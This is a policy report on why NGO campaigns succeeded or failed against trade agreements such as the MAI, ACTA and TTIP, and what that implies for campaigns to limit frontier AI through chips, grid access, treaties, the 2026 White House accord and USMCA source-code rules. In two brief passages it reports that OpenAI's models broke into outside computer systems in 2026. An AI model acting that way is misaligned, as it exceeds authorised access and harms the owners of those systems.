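Weak business support helped the opponents of the Singapore issues, since European companies had never lobbied hard for new investment rules. ACTA is again the exception, because industry wanted it and lost. Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre (2023), in *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy*, suggest why strong support may not help much. A company that expects to gain from an agreement can confront the campaign against it or "dodge" by keeping quiet. Dodging is often safer because confrontation risks a boycott, and they find that businesses rarely try to win over the public. As a result, politicians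 may not be able to tell whether a silent industry wants the agreement or is indifferent to it.

This makes the condition hard to test, because the campaign may have caused the silence. Speaking up does not guarantee success either. Business groups publicly appealed for the ban on digital duties to continue, but it lapsed.

### Complaints that are easy to repeat

A simple complaint matters most when a campaign needs voters' support. ACTA's opponents could say that it threatened the free internet, and AIDS campaigners could say that people were dying because of patents. Agreements can also fail over issues that few voters could explain, as the Doha talks did in 2008 over the threshold for a farm safeguard.

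But many agreements that could attract such a complaint do not. De Bièvre and Poletti (2020), in *Towards Explaining Varying Degrees of Politicization of EU Trade Agreement Negotiations*, rated 14 negotiations by public attention, polarisation of opinion and the range of groups involved. Only TTIP and CETA scored high on all three. The agreement with Japan scored low on all three, although its regulatory provisions were similarly deep. The EU also went further on services with Japan than with the United States. It used the MAI's "top-down" method with Japan but offered the United States only the sectors it listed.

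Meunier and Czesana suggest that the EU's agreement with Japan attracted less protest because the EU negotiated investor protection separately, which removed an obvious target. They also point out that the United States took part in the MAI, Seattle, ACTA and TTIP negotiations, and that opponents of CETA warned that American companies could use it. The first German protests against TTIP coincided with revelations that the United States had spied on Germany. But distrust of America cannot be the whole explanation, because it is also common in France, where there was little opposition to TTIP.

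The amount of protest is a poor guide to the result. TTIP stalled, but most of CETA has applied since 2017. The MAI and ACTA both collapsed, yet a conference version of *Explaining Varying Degrees of Politicization of EU Trade Agreement Negotiations* (De Bièvre and Poletti, 2019) raises the possibility that they were less politicised than either TTIP or CETA.

### What research on lobbying finds

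Studies of everyday trade policy mostly find that NGOs have little influence. *Inclusion without Influence?* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2007) surveyed NGOs and business groups and examined EU policy on access to medicines and on trade agreements with former colonies. It found that NGOs had gained access to policy-makers but had largely failed to change policy. Dür and De Bièvre argue that trade policy affects each of the people NGOs speak for only slightly, so the groups can do little to help or harm a politician's chances of re-election.

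Their result on medicines seems to conflict with the Doha campaign's success, but they were studying EU policy, while that campaign worked largely through African governments that could refuse a new round of trade talks. They also wrote before the European Parliament gained its vote on trade agreements. ACTA supports their explanation even though the NGOs won, because by 2012 voters were phoning their representatives, and supporting the treaty had become risky for those representatives.

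De Bièvre (2014), in *A Glass Quite Empty*, finds little or no NGO influence on day-to-day trade policy and warns against treating self-proclaimed success as influence. But he also argues that activism against any WTO agreement prevented a deal to cut farm subsidies, which would be a very large effect if true. The Doha Round offers little support for that claim, since the main governments had their own reasons to refuse. Opening WTO meetings did not attract a more diverse set of groups either, according to a study by Hanegraaff, Beyers and Braun of 1,992 organisations that attended seven ministerial conferences between 1996 and 2009.

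Research on EU legislation appears to point the other way. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, examined 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. They counted a group as successful if the outcome was closer to what it wanted than no new law would have been. By this measure, 65% of citizen groups succeeded, compared with 39% of business groups.

The measure favours groups that want change. Suppose regulation is scored from 0 (none) to 100 (the strictest possible), and a new law moves it from 0 to 50. A citizen group that wanted 100 is 50 points closer to its goal. A business group that wanted 27, the median business position, is 4 points closer. Citizen groups also often had the Commission on their side, because it was proposing the regulation they wanted. In trade, campaigners defend the status quo against an agreement the Commission proposes, so they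 don't have that ally.

The study's findings about conflict are more useful for trade. Business did about as well as citizen groups when there was little conflict between interest groups, but much worse as conflict grew. It also did worse where the European Parliament helped write the law. This pattern resembles the contrast between ACTA and the quiet extension of copyright in 2011, although Parliament cannot amend a trade agreement.

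Researchers disagree about whether publicity helps. Dür and colleagues found that media attention had no effect of its own on success. Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, studied 56 issues and found that citizen groups had more influence than business over what the EU takes up, but only when they appeared in the media. Business lost influence with the same exposure. Both results could be right, because in a test that pools all groups, a gain for one side would offset a loss for the other.

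Public support also helps, within limits. *With a little help from the people?* (Rasmussen, Mader and Reher, 2018) found that across 50 issues in five European countries, advocates did better when the public agreed with them. The size of the effect depended on how many advocates were lobbying, and public opinion made no difference for some of the most feared lobbyists.

### Why the cases are weak evidence

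Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 14 cases. The cases are also not independent, since NGOs reused their arguments against the MAI before Cancún, and opposition to CETA grew out of the campaign against TTIP. The conditions come from the same cases used to test them, so a good fit partly reflects how they were chosen.

Most of the cases in this report were chosen because they are famous, and protest helps make a trade agreement famous. De Bièvre and Poletti rated 14 EU negotiations for public controversy, scoring eight low and another two low to medium. They call for more research on groups that tried and failed to raise the alarm about an agreement. Without that research, nobody can say how often campaigns fail despite having a good slogan and a reachable parliament.

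In most cases, several causes also operated at once. Lamy (2014), in *The World Trade Organisation*, argues that negotiating everything as one package made trade talks too complex and painfully slow. He ran the WTO during the 2008 breakdown, so he had reason to blame its procedures, but economists with no such stake have made the same criticism. When everyone must agree on everything, campaigners have more chances to obstruct a deal, but there are also more ways for it to fail without them.

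Participants' accounts are also unreliable. NGOs like to claim credit, officials often deny them credit, and opponents can have a reason to exaggerate NGOs' power. For example, the Martens Centre's *NGO Lobbying on Trade and Investment* describes some campaigners against EU trade policy as highly influential while arguing for closer control of the public money they receive.

### What a campaign needs and what only helps

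The only condition present in every case where a campaign clearly changed the result is that some government or parliament had to agree before the rules could take effect or continue. Campaigners could reach that body directly or through its voters. It need not be able to block the rules on its own, although the campaigners' task is much easier when it can.

Blocking an agreement seems nearly always to require that the refusing government have a tolerable alternative to it. None of these campaigns kept a government refusing for long when refusal did it serious harm. For a block to last, the agreement's remaining supporters must also be unable to go ahead without that government, or not care enough to try.

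Divided governments, lukewarm companies and a simple complaint all help a campaign. But ACTA was defeated without divided governments or lukewarm companies, and having a simple complaint did little for the cotton campaign. For frontier AI, then, it matters most whether developers need anyone's consent, and whether those who could withhold it would accept the consequences of doing so.

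## Whether frontier AI development needs consent that campaigns can withhold

When France refused to continue with the MAI, foreign investors kept their existing rights but gained no new ones. A trade agreement has no effect until governments consent to it, so they can block it by refusing. AI companies, by contrast, do not need an international agreement to train a model. If governments try to agree on limits to frontier AI and one of them refuses, the companies continue training models.

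Frontier AI development therefore continues by default. To stop it, opponents need every important developer to stop, whereas one important government's refusal was enough to block the MAI.

### The arithmetic of refusing and stopping

The OECD had 29 members when the MAI failed. Suppose that a treaty, unlike the MAI, needs the agreement of all 29, and that each government independently has a 0.98 probability of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is then only 0.98²⁹, or 56%. If a campaign in one country lowers that government's probability to 0.5, the treaty's chance falls by about half, to 0.5 × 0.98²⁸, or 28%.

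Suppose a campaign has an even chance of stopping each of five American developers of frontier AI, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and that each outcome is independent of the others. Even under this very optimistic assumption, the chance that all five stop is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the campaign were certain to stop one of them, the chance would rise only to 6%. To have an even chance of stopping all five, it would need an 87% chance of stopping each. If three Chinese developers are added at the original even odds, the chance that all eight stop is 0.4%. The chance that at least one of the original five stops is 97%, however, so a campaign could stop one company while the others kept building.

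These sums are valid only if each party decides independently, which is unrealistic. A deal between the United States and China would affect all of their developers at once, and a serious accident could alarm every government in the same week. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared event stops all five developers, and that otherwise each has an independent 37.5% chance of stopping. Each developer's overall chance of stopping is still one half, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. But the chance that all five stop is now about 21%, almost all of it from the shared event.

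A trade agreement is also more likely to pass when governments decide alike. If all 29 governments always did, their treaty would pass 98% of the time. Opponents of a trade agreement therefore benefit when one government rejects what the others accept, while opponents of AI benefit from anything that makes governments or companies act together. The probabilities are invented, but this difference holds for any plausible numbers.

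### The six conditions applied to AI

No single refusal would stop frontier AI development. If Anthropic stopped, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google within days. The American government comes closest to holding a veto, because American companies make the strongest public models. But the best Chinese models are only some months behind, and China's government would have little reason to copy a halt it had not negotiated. An American halt might slow Chinese companies, which use American chips when they can get them and, according to American officials, train their models on the outputs of American ones. But they could continue without the United States, as the TPP's other members did when it left.

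Refusal would also be expensive. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US government's revised estimate, partly because of investment in AI. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the world's largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected a further rise of 75% in 2026. A government that halted development would put much of this spending at risk, and if it acted alone it would still face the dangers of other countries' models.

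These drawbacks could come to seem tolerable if an accident made further AI development look dangerous. Odell found that WTO negotiators became more flexible when their fallback if talks failed got worse, and such an accident would worsen the fallback in AI. But at present the American government has little interest in a halt. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology, and *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes him promoting data center construction and voluntary safety promises on the same day.

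Disagreements between governments about AI help developers, because they make it harder to agree on limits and development continues in the meantime. Similar disagreements between the United States and Europe made the MAI and TTIP easier to stop, because neither could go ahead unless governments agreed.

Business support for AI is strong. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest providers of AI models reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. But the industry is divided in a way that has no parallel in the trade cases. Basu calls Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. In its leaked prospectus for a public share offering, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list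 risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of what they believe than a speech would be. Still, campaigners against the MAI had no document in which an investor described foreign investment in such terms.

The last condition, a complaint that is easy to repeat, is the only one that AI clearly meets in a way that helps campaigners. People can easily understand that companies are building machines they may be unable to control, and in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems. But West African cotton growers also had a simple complaint, and it did little for them because nobody needed their permission.

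### Permissions that AI companies do need

AI companies depend on other people's permission. They need buildings, electricity, chips, money, data and some protection against the cost of lawsuits, and somebody can refuse each of these.

| What a developer needs | Who can refuse it | Whether the work can move |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utilities, grid operators and their regulators | Yes, to another grid or to on-site power, usually with a delay |
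| Building permit | Local and regional governments, sometimes courts | Yes, to another town, state or country |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers, mostly in East Asia | Hardly, because new factories take years |
| Export licence | Mainly the US, Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments | Partly, by renting chips abroad or using domestic ones |
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders and state investment funds | Yes, unless investors lose confidence everywhere |
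| Data rights | Copyright owners, courts, parliaments and privacy regulators | Often, or the company can pay |
| Liability cover | Insurers, and the parliaments and courts that decide who is liable | Partly, and rich companies can bear some losses themselves |

Campaigners can influence building permits most directly, because local councillors answer to a few thousand voters. Residents have already stopped some data centres this way, but a company that loses in one county can apply in the next. Companies can also train a model far from the people who use it. Eco-Business reports that Southeast Asia is emerging as a hub for AI infrastructure, so refusals in America or Europe could send some of the work there.

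Owners of data have mostly won money rather than control over its use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It raised $13 billion from investors the same month. Before the settlement, the judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which doesn't require the author's consent under American law. Some other countries allow more. Japan's copyright law, for example, lets companies train models on most published works without consent.

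A government that wants an industry to exist can replace insurers who refuse to cover it, so their veto is weaker than companies' fear of unlimited claims might suggest. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a nuclear power station accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money for some of the rest. A legislature could instead make AI developers pay for every harm their models cause, which would probably slow them more than an insurer's refusal.

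### Electricity and the grid

Shortages of electricity already limit AI companies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments, projected in its November 2026 annual outlook that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is roughly as much electricity as Japan uses. The outlook lists 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). That is close to the United Kingdom's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than all users now draw at peak, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026).

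*Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), by the energy consultancy Rystad Energy, concludes that over half of the power capacity announced for data centres is unlikely to materialise by 2035. Rystad attributes this to queues for grid connections, slow equipment deliveries and permit delays, not to a lack of capital, which it describes as abundant.

When a campaign defeats a data centre, it may not reduce the total amount of computing that gets built. The developer might never have built the data centre anyway. If the project had a place in the queue for a grid connection, another data centre may take that place and provide the same amount of computing a hundred miles away. To limit the total, campaigners would have to prevent new power lines and power stations. Homes, factories and electric cars need these too, and the wind and solar farms that environmental groups want to connect need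 the power lines.

Governments are also trying to shorten the queues. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term.

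Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas on site. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) finds that most of these projects are in the United States and many are at an early stage. Gas turbines are also scarce, and Rystad Energy reports that manufacturers' order books are full for three years. A gas plant usually needs an air-pollution permit from a state or local regulator, which gives residents another chance to object.

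Grid limits therefore probably slow AI development at many companies at once, but mainly because cables and transformers take time to build. Few of the officials who run the connection queues want to stop AI, and a data centre that is already running keeps its connection while opponents fight the next data centre.

### Permissions that every developer shares

In the arithmetic above, the best chance of stopping five developers came from an event that affected all of them. A refusal could affect them all if they depended on the same supplier, and the chip industry comes closest to providing one. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the chips that frontier models run on. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export these machines.

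The Netherlands is therefore in something like Wallonia's position in 2016. A campaign there would have to persuade one parliament in a country of 18 million people, and success could limit the growth of AI everywhere. But ASML is one of Europe's most valuable companies, and an export ban would hurt it badly. The United States, which supplies essential parts of the machines, would almost certainly retaliate. The Dutch parliament would thus face much more pressure than Wallonia, which gave way after two weeks. Even if the ban held, the machines already in Taiwan would keep producing chips.

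Governments have used their control over chips mainly against one another. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and it persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. These controls slow some developers to keep others ahead. Officials can also loosen them for commercial or diplomatic reasons, as the United States has done more than once. Still, the controls show that a few governments can limit who gets the chips. If those governments agreed on a limit for everyone, they would already have much of what they need to enforce it.

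Developers also raise money from the same capital markets, but no single person or body decides for all investors. In late September 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that during this delay OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If one investor refuses on principle, another can usually take its place. A general loss of confidence would hurt every developer that depends on outside money, but disappointing profits would be more likely to cause it than a campaign would. Even then, Google and Meta could continue for some time on the profits from their other businesses.

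### How governments and companies could block an AI treaty

Separate refusals are unlikely to stop every developer, so campaigners who want a general limit have good reason to seek a treaty. But a treaty needs governments' consent, and a refusal would benefit the companies and governments that prefer no limits. If the United States and China each had a 30% chance of joining and decided independently, the chance of both joining would be 9%.

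In negotiations over a treaty to limit AI, AI companies would be in the position NGOs held against the MAI. They would need only one essential government to refuse, and they would be content if the talks failed. In the United States, they could block ratification by persuading 34 senators. They could also press negotiators for exceptions until the treaty limited very little, much as governments' own lists of exceptions removed most of the MAI's substance.

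Whether companies could block an AI treaty would depend partly on publicity. Business lost the public fight over ACTA, and an AI treaty would attract far more attention than most trade agreements do, so companies could not count on stopping it quietly. But ACTA's opponents needed only a majority in one parliament to reject it. Supporters of an AI treaty would need approval in both the United States and China, and voters have no comparable way to put pressure on the Chinese government.

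### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Campaigners have sometimes dealt with reluctant great powers by going ahead without them. The best-known example is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The NGOs behind it first hoped for a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The convention's members decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed only on limits on how armies could use mines.

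That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign one. They wrote the text in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for years of delay and an exception for the mines defending South Korea, and it stayed out when the others refused. In Ottawa, 122 governments signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999 after 40 had ratified it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined.

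The ban was still valuable because many of the victims lived in countries that joined, such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. When those governments cleared minefields and destroyed their stocks, their people were safer regardless of what the United States and Russia did. Landmines also became disreputable, and exports almost ceased, including from most countries outside the treaty. The United States has used hardly any since the Gulf War of 1991. Russia has nevertheless laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. By early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

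In November 2026, campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, were in much the same position as landmine campaigners in 1996. They had brought their case to the same convention, which now has 128 members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

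*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Russia delayed the start on Monday by blocking the agenda. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028, and a dozen governments wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening every important part of the proposal was in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Supporters then gave up one phrase after another to try to satisfy Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still proposed to negotiate an "instrument" containing "prohibitions and restrictions", but without a commitment that it would be binding. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

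The members accepted that version and gave themselves until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while the coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so he has a motive to make the process look bad. His account of the successive drafts is nevertheless detailed, and it suggests that Russia deserves more blame for the last concessions than his headline implies. He describes both powers as weakening the text earlier in the week, but names only Russia as resisting on the final night. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia, whereas JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both. The difference may not matter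 much, because either power could have refused alone. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes most governments as favouring a binding agreement and those that have the technology as reluctant.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorized him to agree to negotiations. Delegates suspected this was the kind of excuse Putnam warned about, and nobody outside the Russian government can check his claim.

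The WTO's consensus requirement let governments that shared the campaigners' objections block new rules. In Geneva, Russia also used consensus to block rules that campaigners wanted, and Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as the landmine campaign did.

In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people, the only weapon they have banned before armies used it in war. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined the ban. None of them depended on such lasers, and other weapons could serve the same purpose. Military powers already expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, so a similar agreement becomes less likely with each year of talks.

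A treaty without the major powers would achieve less for frontier AI than one did for landmines. A country could protect its people by clearing its own mines, but promising not to build a dangerous model would not protect them from one built in California or Hangzhou. Even a treaty signed by 120 governments would cover few of the leading developers if the United States and China stayed out. Britain could restrict Google's AI laboratory in London, but Google could move much of the work to California.

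Such a group could still refuse to let unsafe models into its markets. This would matter more if the group included the European Union, because AI companies would be reluctant to lose customers there. However, source-code clauses in trade agreements may limit what governments can demand to inspect. A market rule could change how companies test and sell their models, but it would be much less likely to stop them from building more powerful ones for customers elsewhere.

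### The White House accord

The American government's main response to AI risks in 2026 depends on the developers' consent. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. According to Basu, the one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The signing followed a series of safety failures, including the break-ins by OpenAI's models.

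Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. An evaluator can criticise a model, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the legal power to forbid the company to train or release it. A company could also leave the accord without the formal notice that governments must give before leaving a treaty.

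Campaigners can still use the accord for what Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics, in which activists hold the powerful to their own promises. This works best when a promise is specific and public. The promise of outside evaluators is public, and campaigners can check whether a company has hired any much more easily than whether it is behaving responsibly.

The signatories and the administration disagree about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were already accepting responsibility. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't commit anyone to them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

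NAFTA's side agreements were weak, but they still divided the opposition. The accord could similarly satisfy politicians who would otherwise press for a law. If Congress instead made the audits compulsory and let a regulator veto releases, American developers would need permission they do not need now, and campaigners could try to persuade the regulator to withhold it.

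## Trade rules that limit the regulation of AI

If a government made audits of AI models compulsory, its trade agreements might limit what the auditors could demand. Since about 2015, some trade agreements have included rules on software and data that protect technology companies from certain kinds of regulation. Like the MAI, these rules need governments' consent, so campaigners can try to block them with methods that do not work against AI development itself. Campaigners helped to block such rules at the WTO in 2023.

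### Three promises about software and data

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, contains some of the strongest versions of these rules. Three clauses in the text, available from Global Affairs Canada as *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, matter for AI.

The first is a clause on source code, the instructions that programmers write. A member government may not require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by someone from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. Regulators and courts can still obtain code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

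Under another clause, governments may not "prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information" that a company needs for its business, unless the restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. If Canada wanted to stop companies from sending patients' records abroad to train AI models, it would have to show that no milder rule would protect the patients.

The agreement also bans data localisation rules, which require a company to keep its computers in a country in order to do business there. The ban has no public policy exception of its own, so a government that wanted such a rule would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

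Only governments can bring cases under these clauses, so a company that objects to a law has to persuade its own government to act. A government that wins can raise tariffs if the other government refuses to change the law.

The source-code clause protects only foreign owners. The United States can therefore demand any source code from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which are American, while Canada and Mexico can demand it only as the exception allows. Because American companies make the strongest public models, the clause mostly limits America's trading partners.

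### Whether Canada could inspect an American model

Suppose Canada passes a law that bars anyone from releasing a frontier model there until a Canadian regulator has examined the code used to train and run it. The law would make access to an American developer's source code a condition of distribution, which the clause forbids, so Canada would need to rely on the exception.

Canada could argue that its regulator is inspecting one particular model, and that the words "inspection" and "examination" naturally include checks before release. The United States could reply that a case is "specific" only if it was opened for a particular reason, so a routine demand on every developer does not qualify. Canada's reading seems somewhat stronger, because the exception lists inspections separately from investigations and does not mention suspected wrongdoing. If Canada lost that argument, it could claim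 that the law was necessary to protect life or health, but trade tribunals usually ask whether a less restrictive law would have worked.

Canada would have a weaker case if the law sent the code to a private auditing firm, because the exception covers code that a company makes available "to the regulatory body". Much of the expertise in evaluating AI is outside government. A law that only required inspectors to test the model, by giving it tasks and studying the results, would not involve source code. Much safety testing already works this way.

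Model weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training, are harder to classify. They are not source code in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes them as instructions. But the agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" taken to solve a problem or obtain a result, and a company could argue that the weights are part of one. The question is open, and *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from the trade-compliance association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes to the agreement.

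### Audits and forced technology transfer

Campaigners think the exception is too narrow. Public Citizen (2025) told the US Trade Representative that the exception "allows for redress only after documented harm has been done", and that a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The group also objects that the clause hinders independent audits. A speaker testified to Canadian members of parliament that the clause made access to algorithms "difficult or potentially impossible", but added that nobody had tested it yet (openparliament.ca).

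The chapter *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* argues that such rules make it harder for governments to regulate data, which they need to do for purposes such as privacy and security. But it also cites research by Martina Ferracane and Erik van der Marel, who found that restrictions on data flows reduce trade in digital services.

Industry groups reply that the exception already gives regulators what they need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, calls it a "delusive suggestion" that the clause stops governments from reviewing code for a specific investigation. The Chamber reads the text correctly, but it does not answer Public Citizen's complaint about routine checks made when no investigation has begun.

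Companies have a better argument about what governments might do with the code. BSA, which represents software companies, wants the USMCA to keep prohibiting "forced technology transfer", in which a government requires a foreign company to reveal its technology as a condition of entering the market. American companies have long accused China of this. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), trade associations also warned the White House that forced disclosure of code makes malicious cyberactivity easier. People who worry about AI have reason to take this seriously, since someone who stole a frontier model from a careless regulator could remove its safeguards.

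Negotiators could address most of both sides' concerns by explicitly allowing audits before release, including audits by approved outside experts, under strict security. Campaigners who want audits might therefore gain as much by changing the clause as by blocking it.

### The American reversal of 2023

In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed versions of all three rules in WTO talks on electronic commerce. President Biden's Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for them on 25 October 2023. *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder 2023) reports that Tai's office wanted to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. A few weeks earlier the United States had paused similar proposals in talks with Asian and Pacific governments.

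Lori Wallach, who had planned the "Dracula Strategy" against the MAI, was one of the campaigners behind the change. She now led Rethink Trade, and on 19 January 2023 she e-mailed Tai and two senior aides a memo arguing against the existing digital rules. One of the aides, Beth Baltzan, had been a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and was lobbying on the same subject. The Chamber obtained these messages through a freedom of information request.

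Competition officials also intervened. On 22 March Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote to Tai. The letter concerned digital trade and competition rules, according to the House Oversight Committee (2023), whose Republican chairman, James Comer, complained of the commission's "unwarranted influence". The government blacked out nearly everything except the greeting and signatures in the copy it released to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Both agencies were suing large technology companies, which gave them a reason to oppose rules that might shield those companies. That July The American Prospect (2023), a left-leaning magazine, described Khan, Kanter and Tai as members of a "tenuous alliance" under intense pressure from industry lobbyists.

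The AFL-CIO also wanted to change the digital rules, partly so governments could examine the software employers use to manage workers. There is less evidence of its influence, because the e-mails released in January 2024 were with three NGOs.

Congress was divided over the withdrawal, even among Democrats. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had criticised the old position as too friendly to big business. But Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's trade committee, called the withdrawal a "win for China", according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert by the law firm Wiley. In November 32 senators from both parties asked the White House to reverse the withdrawal. Early the next year 50 members of Congress wrote to express concern and 88 others wrote in support of Tai, according to the Hinrich Foundation (2024), which promotes trade.

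Business had often kept quiet in earlier campaigns, but this time the Chamber and other trade associations protested in public and appealed to the White House, where the National Security Council reportedly also disagreed with Tai (House Oversight Committee (2024)). Defenders of the old rules cited the votes that approved the USMCA, 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate (CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*), though few members can have based their vote on the source-code clause. In March 2024 Comer asked five NGOs, including Public Citizen, to preserve their communications with Tai's office (Inside U.S. Trade's *Comer*). Despite this opposition, Tai did not restore the proposals.

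### How much the campaigners caused

The Chamber concludes from the e-mails that Wallach and her allies were determining decisions. It has a motive to think so, since a policy looks less legitimate if activists dictated it. The e-mails are good evidence that the campaigners had access to senior officials, and the order of events fits the Chamber's account. But some officials already shared the campaigners' suspicion of large technology companies, and the competition agencies could have raised the same objections on their own.

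The campaign's influence was probably moderate. Wallach gave sympathetic officials a detailed legal argument, and the 88 members of Congress showed that Tai had political support. Without the NGOs, Tai might well have kept the proposals but pressed for them less. The NGOs did not need large protests because the head of a single office could withdraw a proposal without a vote.

It is less certain that the withdrawal changed the WTO agreement. Digital Watch's *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations* reports that talks on data flows and source code halted when the United States withdrew its support. But *Breaking Down the U.S. Reversal on Digital Trade* notes that the American proposals were among the most contentious, and describes the withdrawal as more a signal than a substantive change. China, which was also in the talks, was unlikely to accept free data flows.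 Gao's *The Joint Statement on E-commerce* explains that China had joined to shape the rules from the inside. The source-code rule had better prospects because the EU had proposed its own version.

### A WTO agreement without the three clauses

The negotiators announced a final text in July 2024 (WTO, *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce*, 2024). Besides the ban on digital duties, its 38 articles cover matters such as electronic signatures, spam and consumer protection. None of them restricts demands for source code, protects data flows or bans localisation. CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies, complained that the text "excluded core provisions". The United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Türkiye and five other participants did not endorse the text.

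In March 2026, 66 WTO members took the agreement forward outside the WTO's rulebook. They include the EU, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, and account for about 70% of world trade, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. One more member has since joined, but the United States, India and Brazil have not.

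The agreement is not yet in force. In June Singapore's ambassador called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible target" for reaching the required 45 acceptances (Kanth (2026), in *WTO*). In October Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement, which runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*). Under the 2024 text, acceptance by the EU counts as 27, one for each member state. Only about 40 of the 67 participants are outside the EU, so the agreement cannot take effect without the EU unless more governments join. The European Parliament, which rejected ACTA, therefore has close to a veto, though a treaty about electronic invoices is unlikely to provoke protests like those against ACTA.

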